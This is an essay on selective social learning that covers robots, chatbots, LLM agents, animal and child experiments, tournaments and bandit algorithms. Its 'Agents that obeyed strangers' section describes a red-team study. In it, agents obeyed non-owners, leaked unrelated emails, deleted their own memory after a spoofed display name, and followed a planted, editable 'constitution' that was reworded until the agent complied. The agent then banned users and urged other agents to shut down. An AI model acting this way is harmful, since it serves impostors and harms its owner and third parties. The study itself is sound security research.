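A robot can also imitate a good demonstration badly. *Robust Instant Policy* (Oh, Salcedo-Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for robots controlled by an ordinary language model. The model reads a few demonstrations converted into lists of coordinates and writes out a path for the gripper, but sometimes the path is very different from anything in the demonstrations. The method therefore generates several paths and combines them statistically, giving little weight to outliers.

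The method fits a Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal curve, to the gripper positions at each moment. If a position lies r units from the fitted centre, measured in terms of the curve's width, its weight in the fit is proportional to

1 / (1 + r²/ν)

where ν controls how sensitive the fit is to outliers. With ν = 3, a position ten units away counts about a thirty-fourth as much as one at the centre. As ν grows very large, the method turns into ordinary averaging, in which every position counts equally. In tests on ten everyday tasks, the full system's success rate was at least 26 per cent higher than those of competing methods.

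"Robust" in the title means robust to the model's own errors, and the method assumes that the demonstrations come from an expert. Suppose the language model proposes gripping a banana at 10, 10, 11, 10 and 40 centimetres from the edge of a table. The method will settle near 10 and largely ignore the 40. But if a malicious demonstrator showed the robot 40 centimetres, most of the proposals will cluster there, and the method may discard the correct one. Agreement among repeated outputs shows that the model is consistent with its input, even if that input is wrong.

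### Chatbots that echoed the public

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot modelled on a young American woman, on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that the chatbot would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes how, within hours, Tay was repeating racist and political abuse, and then producing its own. Microsoft took it offline and apologised.

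People misled Tay on purpose. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users, and Statt, in *Microsoft apologizes for 'offensive and hurtful tweets' from its AI bot*, reports a general belief that they came from the message board 4chan. Some of the abuse was repetition, because Tay would repeat a message if a user asked it to. Microsoft attributed the attack to a "specific vulnerability" but did not explain what it was, as The Next Web (2016) noted. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether the abuse that Tay composed itself came from the current conversation, stored conversations or further training. This makes Tay weak evidence about learning with fixed weights, though it is often used as a warning about machines that learn from strangers.

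Microsoft had also prepared for abuse by installing filters and testing Tay with a small group of users before the release. Those users evidently did not behave like the people who attacked it, so the test group did not represent the public.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update to the software that feeds the language model. The company said that old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, for 16 hours, and that the fault was independent of the language model.

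On this account, Grok's case is closer to in-context learning than Tay's, because the same model behaved differently when its input changed. But a faulty instruction started the change in behaviour. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the update's instructions to Grok included not being "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". According to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*, xAI said that Grok had voiced unethical or controversial opinions to engage the user.

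Laboratory results make this combination plausible but don't confirm it. In tests by Afonin and colleagues, instructing Gemini 3 Pro to prioritize the context made it more susceptible to misleading examples. The same instruction had no such effect on Grok 4, which is a later model than the one behind the July posts.

Many of the people whose posts Grok echoed were probably writing for other users, not trying to teach it anything, and they were unrepresentative of the people a public chatbot should serve. Others may have provoked it deliberately. Musk blamed these users when he said, in a post quoted by PolitiFact, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. He attributed the failure to obedience, whereas the company said the bot had picked up views from existing posts. Both accounts could be partly true, but both come from people with an interest in how the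 public understood the failure. Determining how much each explains would require the prompts that Grok received that day.

### Agents that obeyed strangers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a test in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of AI agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to email, files and chat. Some used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and others used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it by email or on Discord, a chat service. The people who misled the agents were researchers playing attackers, so for the test they count as malicious.

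Most of the failures happened because agents obeyed requests from people who had no authority to make them. Nobody had shown the agents a behaviour to copy. Two agents listed, created and moved files for a researcher who was not their owner and gave no clear reason. Another researcher complained to an agent called Ash about a lost email, said that time was short and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash listed 124 emails and then supplied the contents of nine that had nothing to do with the researcher.

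In another case, a researcher pretended to have that authority by changing their display name to that of Ash's owner. In the channel they had already been using, Ash checked the account's permanent number and refused. In a new private channel, where it could not see the earlier conversation, Ash accepted the name and deleted the files that held its memory and its description of its own character. The DeepMind agent cannot be fooled by a false name because it sees only bodies and movements, whereas a system that reads text receives claims about who is speaking in the same input as everything else.

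The longest-lasting attack used a planted instruction. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the linked web page, and later added invented holidays on which agents should behave in particular ways. Ash refused to follow these additions about half the time, but the researcher reworded them after each refusal until Ash complied. Ash tried to get other agents to shut down, and it removed people from the server when the document listed them as banned. It also passed the link to another agent without being asked.

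OpenClaw loads an agent's instructions and memory from text files at every turn, and the agent can edit those files. A bad influence can therefore carry over into a new conversation even though the model's weights never change.

Recent speakers also had a strong influence. Ash agreed to leave the server after a researcher pressed it for over an hour, but it immediately reversed its decision when its owner told it to stay. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully. This is only analogous to the finding that harmful examples have more effect at the end of a prompt, because the owner also had the right to decide and nobody tested the same messages in a different order.

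The agents did resist some attacks. One refused more than 14 variations on a request that included false system commands, and another would not edit its owner's stored emails. The study shows what can go wrong when untrusted people have direct access to an agent, which OpenClaw advises against. It gives no overall success rate for the attacks, because the researchers were looking for failures and did not record every unsuccessful attempt.

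Two episodes came closer to social learning, and nobody tried to mislead the learner in either. In one, an agent called Doug found a way to download research papers and passed its method to another agent, Mira. The method failed on Mira's machine, so Mira reported the error, tried Doug's other suggestions and found one that worked. Unlike the DeepMind agent with the anti-expert, Mira changed its approach when the results were bad.

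In the other episode, Doug warned Mira that a researcher's requests to move files looked like an attempt to probe their systems. Mira had already complied, but said it would refuse such requests in future. Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so it may have been lost when the conversation ended.

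## How do people and other animals avoid copying the wrong models?

In biology, a model, or demonstrator, is an individual that others copy. People and many other animals learn from demonstrators all their lives, and some of those demonstrators are incompetent, dishonest or out of date. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* notes that indiscriminate copying arguably accounts for only a very small minority of the social learning observed in the wild. The rest is selective social learning, in which the learner decides whom to copy, what to copy and when to explore alone. One reason to be selective, according to evolutionary theory, is that a population whose copiers never check anything may gain nothing from copying.

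### Copiers who never check

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, imagined an animal called the snerdwump. Its environment is always in one of two states, and each state suits a different behaviour. Some snerdwumps work out the current state for themselves, which takes time or energy or puts them in danger. The others copy a random member of the previous generation.

When copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy worked out the answer only one generation ago, so they get fairly fresh information without having to work it out themselves. As copiers become common, they increasingly copy other copiers, and their information gets older. If everyone copied, nobody would notice when the environment changed.

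Let b be the benefit of behaving correctly, c the share of that benefit that individual learning costs, and p the proportion of copiers. In each generation there is a probability u of a disturbance, after which either state is equally likely. If copying is free, the two kinds of snerdwump gain

individual learner: b(1 − c)

copier: b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

The copier's formula adds up the value of information across all ages. The chance that somebody worked out the copied behaviour exactly t generations ago is p^(t−1)(1 − p), and the chance that no disturbance has happened since is (1 − u)^t.

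Suppose, with invented numbers, that individual learning uses up half the benefit, b, and a disturbance happens in one generation out of ten. A lone copier gains 0.9b and an individual learner 0.5b, so natural selection makes copiers more common. Once they make up eight-ninths of the population, a copier's gain has fallen to 0.5b and the increase stops. The average snerdwump is then exactly as well off as if nobody copied.

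This result became known as Rogers' paradox, because many people assumed that culture could only have evolved by making those who have it better off. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* summarises two replies. Boyd and Richerson pointed out that the result holds only if the sole benefit of copying is to avoid the burden of learning for oneself. Enquist and colleagues showed that the paradox disappears if individuals supplement copying with some learning of their own. The DeepMind agent did not supplement its copying in this way when it followed the anti-expert.

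### Why copying won a tournament

Copying did much better in a computer tournament that Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010) describe in *Why Copy Others?* The organisers offered €10,000 for the best rules on when to copy and when to learn alone, and received 104 entries. Each entry controlled simulated agents in a world with 100 possible behaviours. A few behaviours had high payoffs, most had low ones, and any payoff could change from one round to the next.

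In each round an agent innovated, observed or exploited. An agent that innovated learned a random new behaviour and its exact payoff. An agent that observed learned a behaviour that another agent was performing, though it might get the behaviour or the payoff wrong. An agent that exploited performed a behaviour it already knew, which was the only way to earn anything. Agents lived for 50 rounds on average, and higher earners were more likely to have offspring, which inherited their parents' rules. An entry's score was its share of the population towards the end of a simulation.

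The winner, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing. When the organisers rewrote it to learn only by innovating, it came last among the ten finalists. The organisers had not expected copying to do so well, because observing took as much time as innovating. In the opening phase, the agent learned no new behaviour from 53 per cent of its observations, mostly because it had seen something it already knew.

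Copying worked because agents gained most by using the best behaviour they knew, so observers saw behaviour that demonstrators had already chosen over their alternatives. When the organisers ran simulations without this selection, copying did poorly.

The tournament drew its payoffs from an exponential distribution, so the benefit of copying demonstrators who perform the best behaviour they know is easy to calculate. If payoffs average 1, a new behaviour tried at random has an expected payoff of 1. When a demonstrator knows k random behaviours and performs the best one, copying it has an expected payoff of 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/k, or about 2.3 if k is five.

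The same arithmetic applies to demonstrators the tournament left out. A malicious demonstrator who knows five behaviours and performs the worst shows the copier one worth only 0.2, far less than the copier would find alone. A very careless demonstrator who performs any of the five at random shows behaviours worth 1 on average, no better than exploring. The same is true of an unrepresentative demonstrator who performs a personal favourite, if that person's tastes are unrelated to the copier's.

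The winning entry did protect itself against stale information. It estimated the current value of a behaviour as

w(1 − q)^i + m(1 − (1 − q)^i)

where w is the payoff it recorded i rounds ago, m is the average payoff of all behaviours and q is the estimated chance that a payoff changes in any round. With an average of 2 and a one-in-ten chance of change, a payoff of 10 recorded ten rounds ago counts as about 4.8. But discountmachine could not protect itself against bad sources, because agents had no way to recognise one another.

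Its success also came partly at the expense of others. When all the finalists competed together, agents earned less on average than they did in populations where every agent used the same lower-ranking entry. Heavy copiers had displaced some of the agents that discovered new behaviours, much as they do in Rogers's model.

### Rules for choosing whom to copy

*Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* reports that researchers have documented at least 26 strategies for learning from others since the 1980s. Many are rules of thumb that rely on a visible sign of a good demonstrator, and a malicious demonstrator can try to fake that sign.

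One common rule is to copy whoever is doing best. Both people and sticklebacks, a small fish, copy individuals they have seen getting the highest payoffs, according to a review in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas, 2023). The rule works well when the copier can see a demonstrator's whole record. A gambler can exploit it by showing off winnings and hiding losses, and a fraudster can exploit it by renting a sports car to look rich.

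Learners who copy prestigious people don't have to measure success themselves, since others have apparently done so already. Taylor-Davies and colleagues report that chimpanzees prefer to copy older and higher-ranking individuals, and that children prefer to copy adults over other children, even when the other children know more about the task. Prestige earned in one field can also mislead people in another. It can grow without any skill behind it if people admire someone mainly because others do, and an impostor can start that process by buying followers.

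A learner that follows the majority needs no information about individuals, but anyone who controls most of the apparent crowd can exploit the rule. An honest crowd can also mislead the learner if its members all copied the same mistaken person.

People can guard against unrepresentative demonstrators by copying those who resemble them, because what suits similar people is more likely to suit the copier. However, accent, dress and group membership are only rough guides to what a person needs, and a stranger can imitate them. Children also trust familiar teachers more than unfamiliar ones, which is harder to exploit quickly because a malicious demonstrator would have to spend time with them first.

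These rules may not all be separate instincts. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that one general process of learning from reward can explain key parts of them. If so, learners come to prefer the kinds of demonstrators they were rewarded for copying before, and someone who grew up among honest experts may have had no reason to learn caution.

### When actions count for more than words

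The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that learners also look for signs of belief that are hard to fake, which he called credibility-enhancing displays. These are acts that would seem harmful or wasteful to someone who did not hold the belief they express. Eating a wild mushroom is much better evidence that a person believes it is edible than saying so, because few people would eat one that they thought was poisonous.

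Bollinger, Gillingham and colleagues (2018), in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods*, tested the idea on a campaign for home solar panels in 58 American towns. Volunteer organisers encouraged their neighbours to install panels through the campaign, though many of the organisers did not do so themselves. Organisers who did recruited 62.8 per cent more residents than those who did not.

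Organisers who bought panels might also have been keener or better informed. To address this, a near-final draft of the study by Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues (2018) uses the suitability of each organiser's roof to estimate the effect. An organiser could install panels only if the roof got enough sun, which should have nothing to do with enthusiasm. The effect remained under this method.

They also asked 200 people online how likely they would be to install panels after reading about an organiser. On a seven-point scale, the average answer was 5.06 if the organiser had installed them and 3.97 if not. In a further experiment, 399 people were told they had accidentally overheard the organiser's private opinion. The average was 4.89 when the organiser had no panels but privately praised them, and 2.46 when the organiser had installed them but privately doubted their benefits. Installing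 panels therefore mattered mainly as evidence of what the organiser believed.

Credibility-enhancing displays are useful against liars but much less useful against people who are sincerely wrong. The visiting restaurant chef, who likes very salty food, will happily eat the dish. Malicious demonstrators can also choose acts that harm other people more than themselves. A flatmate who keeps no food in the freezer loses nothing by leaving it open, so the robot should not take the open door as proof of sincerity.

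### Whom do young children believe?

Preschool children keep track of who has been right. In experiments with 119 three- and four-year-olds, published in 2005, Koenig and Harris had two speakers name familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly. The speakers then gave conflicting names for an object the children had never seen. Four-year-olds asked the previously accurate speaker for information and believed the answers, but three-year-olds did not reliably do so. Both age groups preferred a speaker who knew the names of things to one who admitted not knowing.

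Recognising a deceiver takes longer. Mascaro and Sperber found in 2009 that three-year-olds already preferred to believe a kind informant over a mean one, but children did not understand that a known liar's statement is false until about four. At about the same age, they began to work out for themselves that somebody who means to deceive them will say something false, and they kept getting better at this over the next two years.

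Adults also adjust to an adviser's motives. Taylor-Davies and colleagues describe an experiment by Diaconescu and colleagues in which people repeatedly chose between two options, with advice from someone who had reason either to help or to mislead them. Participants followed the advice to the extent that they believed the adviser wanted to help.

### Why do children copy useless steps?

Children who are careful about whom to believe can still copy actions uncritically. *The hidden structure of overimitation* (Lyons, Young and Keil, 2007) describes a study of children between three and five. The researchers first taught the children to identify pointless actions on familiar objects, such as stroking a plastic jar with a feather before taking out the toy inside. The children then watched an adult inefficiently operate unfamiliar objects whose workings they could see.

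The children still copied the pointless steps, which the researchers called overimitation. They did so under time pressure and even after the adult told them to copy only what was necessary. In an earlier experiment by Horner and Whiten, children and chimpanzees both tended to copy every step of opening an opaque box. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees left out the steps that visibly did nothing, but the children kept copying them.

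Lyons and colleagues regard this as an error about cause and effect. They think a child who sees an adult deliberately perform a step automatically concludes that the step helps make the object work, and that a warning comes too late because the child already holds the false belief.

Other psychologists think the child may have good reasons for copying the unnecessary step. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a view in which children learn the step as a social rule about the proper way to do something, and expect everyone else to follow it. On another account, children assume at first that every step is somehow relevant and drop the useless ones later. That would be a sensible way to learn about an object too complicated to understand at first sight.

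A second computer tournament supports the idea that uncritical copying can succeed. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) describes a tournament with 51 entries in which agents could spend time improving behaviours they already knew. While behaviours were still crude, entries that improved them selectively did better than a simple rule of observing once and repeating that behaviour for life. Once the behaviours were highly refined, the simple rule could displace the cleverer entries. By then, almost anything a newcomer saw was better than what it could have discovered alone, so further learning was a waste of time. Most people are in this position with mobile phones, which they could not redesign themselves.

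The tournament and the experiments explain different things, so both can be right. Children may have evolved to assume that an adult's deliberate actions matter because doing so is usually useful, even though it gives them false beliefs about particular objects. The tournament does not show that this happened, since its agents chose among whole behaviours and never had to decide which steps to keep.

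Whichever account is right, uncritical copying is sensible only when the demonstrators are doing what works. No agent in the second tournament had any reason to mislead another, and improving a behaviour always raised its payoff. Children have some protection against careless demonstrators, because in other experiments they copied intentional actions and left out mistakes and failed attempts. The same habit makes them easier for a malicious demonstrator to mislead, since the harmful step is intentional. However, the steps in these experiments were useless but harmless, so we cannot tell from the results whether children would be as persistent with a step that hurt them.

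### Working out what a demonstrator wants

Adults often go beyond rules of thumb and consider what a demonstrator knows and is trying to do. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, studied it with an online treasure hunt in which barriers blocked some of the chests. To pass a barrier, a player needed an amulet of the same colour, which only one of the wizards of that colour had. The player did not know which wizard had it, but a computer-controlled expert did. At each step the player could move or, at a lower cost than moving, watch the expert take one step.

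The 222 people recruited for the study watched the expert only when watching was likely to help. On one map they watched for about three steps on average, and by then the expert's direction showed which wizard was the right one. When the same map had two more wizards, they watched for seven. When they needed a red amulet and the expert seemed to be heading for a blue one, most did not watch at all.

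*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* explains these choices with a model that compares the cost of acting now with the expected cost of watching first. In the notation of a larger study by the same group, *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026), the expected cost of watching is

Q = Σ pᵢ (c Tᵢ + Cᵢ)

Each i is a possible combination of what the other agent wants and what it believes, and pᵢ is the probability of that combination given that agent's movements so far. Tᵢ is the number of steps the player would have to watch, c is the cost of watching one step, and Cᵢ is the cost of finishing the task afterwards. The player watches if Q is lower than the cost of acting now.

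In an example with invented numbers, a player would lose 40 points by acting now and 1 point for each step spent watching an expert. If the expert wants the same colour of amulet as the player, four steps of watching will reveal the right wizard, and the player will then lose 20 points travelling. If the expert wants something else, the player will learn this after three steps and still lose the 40. With a 70 per cent chance that the expert wants the same amulet, Q, the expected loss from watching first, is about 30, so watching is worthwhile. With a 10 per cent chance, Q is about 41, so the player should go ahead alone, even if the expert is perfectly competent.

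The 2026 study recruited 321 adults for four experiments. The model's predictions closely matched how long people watched, scoring 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Versions that ignored the other agent's goals and beliefs, or did not weigh the drawbacks of watching, scored no more than 0.21.

In the last experiment, participants could watch an expert or a novice who was also searching for the amulet. They watched the novice when there were few wizards and the novice was about to visit one, because the novice's next move would show whether it had found the amulet. When there were many wizards, one visit ruled out very little, so they preferred the expert. A learner that ranked demonstrators by skill alone would have missed the information in the novice's search.

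People watched others somewhat more than the model predicted, including agents that were not worth watching under the model. The researchers suggest that participants may have been curious or unsure of their own judgement. Judging others was also easier in the game than it usually is, because the computer-controlled agents pursued their own goals without trying to teach or deceive anyone, and the instructions identified the expert.

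The experiment by Taylor-Davies and colleagues comes closest to testing unrepresentative demonstrators. They recruited 150 British adults for a game about collecting coloured gems, in which the points each colour was worth differed between players. Participants watched two simulated agents choose gems, one with the same point values as theirs and one with different values.

The researchers then hid the gems' locations, so that participants could see only which way each agent had gone. Of the 72 people in this part of the study, 63 followed the agent that shared their values. When new gems of unknown value appeared, 50 of them still followed that agent in one round and 55 in the next. They had inferred from its earlier choices that it would probably keep liking what they liked.

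The other 78 participants had to make a longer inference. They saw two new agents, each making the same choices as one of the original pair, and then decided which newcomer to follow. In the first round, 52 chose the newcomer whose choices matched those of the agent with their own values. In the second round only 41 did, about as many as would be expected by chance, perhaps because some wanted to find out what the other gem was worth. Many participants across the study also said they had chosen at random, so the game may understate how well people can do this when they try.

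A demonstrator's choices are a better guide to similarity than an accent or a uniform, but a malicious demonstrator could fake similar preferences by choosing the same gems as the participant while the gems' values were known.

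## Can agents be trained to choose whom to copy?

The DeepMind agent never had to learn when to stop following a partner, because every partner in its training knew the right order. Shah and colleagues report that the agent's developers proposed training it with a wider range of partner bots. Some of these could make mistakes or pursue their own goals, so that following them would sometimes reduce the agent's reward. There appears to be no published test of this proposal on the DeepMind agent, but researchers have tried parts of it on other agents.

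### How many bad partners would training need?

The five-sphere game gives a rough answer. Over 20 entries, an agent that always follows its partner scores 20 with an expert and −18 with an anti-expert. An agent that stops at the first penalty and works out the right order can score 20 and 18. If a fraction q of the training episodes has an anti-expert and the rest have an expert, the average scores are

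always follow: 20 − 38q

follow selectively: 20 − 2q

The selective agent's advantage is 36q points, where q is the share of episodes with an anti-expert. With one anti-expert in every 100 episodes, the advantage is 0.36 points, less than 2 per cent of the score, and training could easily fail to reinforce it. With one in every four, it is 9 points. Including anti-experts in only a few episodes would therefore not be enough to teach an agent to choose whom to copy.

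An agent trained only with perfect experts and perfect anti-experts might learn the shortcut of ignoring everything a partner does after a single penalty. That would be a mistake with a careless partner who is usually right. Training would have to include partners who err at many different rates, and some whose reliability changes partway through an episode.

More varied training has fixed similar failures in simpler games. In one of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent earns reward by collecting apples, loses it when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. One agent was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had seen worlds without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained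 on 200-step episodes. More varied training also stopped the CoinRun agent from running past the coin. In both games, however, the researchers already knew which feature of the training had caused the failure.

### Partners whose success is visible

Ndousse and colleagues gave their agents a direct sign of who was worth watching. Their grid game, which inspired GoalCycle3D, has three goals that look alike and a penalty of 1.5 points for visiting one out of order. The experts are better at finding the order but don't know it in advance, and they receive the same penalty for wrong guesses as the other agents.

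Each agent's colour shows how well it has been doing. If r is the reward at the current time step, the agent's record c changes according to

c_t = 0.99 c_(t−1) + r_t, if r_t is zero or more

c_t = 0, if r_t is negative

The agent's colour is a mixture of red and blue, and the share of blue is 1/(1 + e^(−c)), where c is the agent's record. If an agent reaches a correct goal every ten steps, its record is 1 after the first goal, 1.90 after the second and 2.72 after the third, and its colour is 73, 87 and 94 per cent blue. One wrong goal resets the record to 0 and the colour to an even mixture. An anti-expert in this game would lose its record at almost every goal, so others could recognise it by its colour.

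At the start of an episode, the trained agents waited while an expert tried the goals and took the penalties, then began to follow it once it had found the order. Most of the agents that learned to do this outscored the experts, but some training runs produced agents that had learned nothing useful. When the researchers removed the penalty, agents had little reason to watch anyone and learned to explore alone.

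Training beside imperfect experts still produced better agents than training alone, though only one run in five outscored those experts. The researchers also tested agents in a maze with a hidden goal, a setting in which they had not trained, and added two randomly moving bots alongside the experts. The agents still did better than those trained alone or by imitation learning. This is the study's closest test of whom agents choose to copy, but a randomly moving bot is easy to reject because it doesn't purposefully lead agents to the wrong place, as an anti-expert does.

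One agent that always trained alongside experts first learned to solve the three-goal game by itself, then came to depend on the experts, and its score when alone fell. After about 500,000 episodes, the researchers switched a copy of this agent to a mixture of 75 per cent solo episodes and 25 per cent social ones. The copy kept its ability to learn from experts and did better alone than agents that had only trained alone. The comparison follows a single training run, but it suggests that an agent can learn from others and still manage when nobody trustworthy is around, which the DeepMind agent could not do.

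The colour makes the problem much easier than it would be in a kitchen, where no colour change marks a cook's mistakes. Ndousse and colleagues acknowledge assuming that such signals are visible, and they leave the case of experts with different goals to later work. A partner succeeding at a different goal would look just as blue, so the signal does not protect against unrepresentative demonstrators.

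The method has also failed to transfer to a more complicated game. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, placed learners beside trained experts in a world where agents gather materials, make tools and fend off monsters. Learners who could not see the experts completed an average of 15.4 of the game's 22 achievements. Those who could see them completed 14.4 with ordinary training and 15.4 with the extra training target used by Ndousse and colleagues. The experts completed only 15.8, so the learners had very little left to learn from them. The result is therefore only weak evidence that social learning is impossible in such a world, but it does show that seeing an expert does not guarantee it.

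### How faulty should a training partner be?

The study by Cook and colleagues is the closest test of the proposed fix, because it trained agents beside faulty partners to teach them that others may be wrong and that they should copy selectively. The partner, called an oracle, could see the answer to the task, but the researchers corrupted some of what it saw. As a result, it sometimes headed straight for a wrong goal, whereas the noisy bot in the DeepMind tests moved unsteadily toward the right one.

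Each episode gave the agent several attempts at the same task, and the oracle was visible less often with each attempt. With four attempts, the agent could see the oracle at every step of the first, about two-thirds of the steps in the second, one-third in the third, and none in the last. After training, the researchers replaced the oracle with an agent from a previous generation, which had already worked on the same task, and measured whether each generation improved on the one before.

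In the digit-guessing game, very accurate oracles made agents over-reliant, while oracles that were too random taught them little about learning from others. Agents trained with oracles that made an intermediate amount of error went on to outperform those oracles. In a navigation game, where an agent must find its partner and keep up with it, the best oracles were more accurate but still imperfect. Even so, scores usually dipped in the last attempt or two, when the agents were mostly or entirely on their own.

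Ndousse and colleagues found that better experts produced better learners. This seems to contradict Cook and colleagues' result, but the two studies measured different things. Ndousse and colleagues scored agents while experts were present, when a more accurate partner is more useful. Cook and colleagues measured whether agents could improve on what their predecessors had shown them, which requires noticing and correcting mistakes. Cook and colleagues' oracles also knew the answer from the start, while the experts in the earlier study had to look for it in front of the learner.

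The best amount of error differed between two fairly similar games, so neither result gives designers a single right amount. Cook and colleagues also did much of the choosing for their agents. In the navigation game, the program picked the previous generation's best performer as the demonstrator. In the digit game, agents could see all three members of that generation, but the program listed them in order of performance, so an agent could do well by learning to trust a position on the list. In another version, each generation learned by changing its weights during training, and the order carried no information. Those agents had to find out for themselves whom to imitate, but they had a whole training run on one sequence to do it.

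None of the partners tried to mislead anyone. The study shows that some exposure to error during training can make agents less dependent on their partners, but not whether they would stop following a partner that was wrong at every step.

### Judging peers by one's own results

A learner that cannot see how well others are doing can still check whether their choices agree with its own experience. Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026) built a method on this principle in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*. It applies to bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. The learner sees its peers' choices but not their payoffs, and it doesn't know whether they share its goal.

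From its own rewards, the learner calculates b(a), the probability that option a is the best. It also keeps a running estimate of p_i(a), how often peer i chooses option a, giving more weight to recent choices. It then scores each peer, and itself, with

Z_i = Σ b(a) × p_i(a)^(1/c)

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. A high score means that the peer chooses consistently and that the learner's own experience supports those choices. The learner follows the highest scorer, though it still weights that peer's choices by its own beliefs. If its own score is highest, it relies on its own experience alone. (The original expresses the same rule as minimising a quantity borrowed from physics, free energy, which here equals −c log Z.)

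Suppose there are three options and c is ½. From the learner's experience so far, the options have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent of being the best. These invented numbers give the following scores.

| Source | How often it chooses options 1, 2 and 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.487 |
| Peer with different tastes | 5%, 90%, 5% | 0.245 |
| The learner itself | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.244 |
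| Random peer | 33% each | 0.111 |
| Saboteur | 5%, 5%, 90% | 0.083 |

The learner follows the expert and ignores the saboteur, although both are equally consistent. If the expert left, the learner would narrowly prefer the peer with different tastes to its own judgement. More experience would correct this, because once its beliefs in the three options reached 70, 20 and 10 per cent, its own score would be 0.352 and that peer's 0.164. At the beginning, when its beliefs favour no option, the expert and the saboteur have the same score, so the learner cannot tell them apart.

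Mirzaei and colleagues prove that the learner's choices eventually become optimal, and their simulations agree with the pattern in the table. The simulations used ten options, the best of which paid off 90 per cent of the time. When the only peer chose at random or always took the worst option, the learner soon did about as well as it would have alone. An older method, which assumes that peers are probably pursuing the same goal, did very badly with these peers. The new method also found the one useful peer in a group with three saboteurs and two random choosers. A peer that always took the second-best option influenced the learner early on, but lost that influence once the learner had more experience.

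In the test most relevant to demonstrators whose behaviour changes, one peer began as a perfect expert and became steadily more random over 1,000 trials, while another began at random and steadily became an expert. The learner switched from copying the first to copying the second. The method also tolerated errors in the learner's observations of its peers' actions.

With the standard settings, the older, more trusting method tended to do better than the new one when a true expert was present, because it didn't wait for confirmation. The new method also ignores a saboteur that always takes the worst option, when it could use that peer's choices to rule options out.

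This rule shows that an agent can tell good peers from bad without being told which are which, provided that it gets accurate rewards of its own after every choice. But people designed the rule, so it does not show that training would produce the same behaviour in a neural network. A bandit task is also much simpler than a kitchen task, because a choice in one trial does not change what is possible in the next.

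### Language models choosing whom to copy

Language models might be better placed to choose whom to copy, since they can reason about what they see. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) gave a bandit problem with 25 options to groups of ten copies of a model. In each of 100 rounds, an agent could look at one peer's latest choice and its payoff before choosing an option. Looking carried no penalty beyond the tokens the agent used to decide. Each agent had 4,096 tokens for all its reasoning in a round, and earned nothing if it ran out before choosing.

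The peers were worth watching: agents that used a simple algorithm to choose between them and exploring alone earned about 0.26 more per round than agents using a similar rule without peers. The algorithm kept a running score for each peer and for exploring alone, added a bonus for sources it had tried less often, and picked the highest total.

The three language models in the test did not clearly benefit from access to peers. With it, they earned between 30 and 52 per cent less reward per token. Only the largest drop, for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. For the other two models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, total reward hardly changed, and reward per token fell mainly because they used more tokens.

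When a GPT-OSS-20B agent used an option it had copied, that option was better than any it had found itself in 93 per cent of the cases where a comparison was possible. But groups of these agents soon settled on a few options and stopped looking for others, the problem Rogers described in populations of copiers. Some agents also thought for so long about whom to watch that they never acted. Qwen's agents completed a choice in 81 per cent of rounds with peers and 98 per cent of rounds without them.

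Jha and colleagues tried to fix both problems. Reserving half the tokens for the final choice let more of Qwen's agents act in time. Forcing agents to try something new in 15 per cent of rounds made GPT-OSS-20B's choices more varied. Neither change gave agents with peers a reliable advantage over agents working alone with the same change, so the models were also failing to weigh what they observed against the information they already had.

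In a second experiment, groups of five agents wrote and revised skill files, the instructions an agent reads before it starts a task, and could copy and revise one another's files. Two larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash, did no better with peers than alone for the same number of tokens, although GPT-OSS-120B used fewer tokens overall. By the end, all five files in a GPT-OSS-120B group typically descended from a single early revision, compared with nearly five separate ancestors when agents worked alone. The files in a GLM-5.3-Flash group had about two ancestors.

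The timing of observation also mattered. When each GLM agent had exactly four chances to look at a peer, groups that spread them over the whole run finished 2.4 percentage points higher than groups that used them all in the first ten rounds, when peers had often produced nothing worth copying.

Both models also looked most often at the peers listed first, though those peers scored no better on average than the others. The list was always in the same order, so the experiment can't show whether the models favored certain positions or certain peers.

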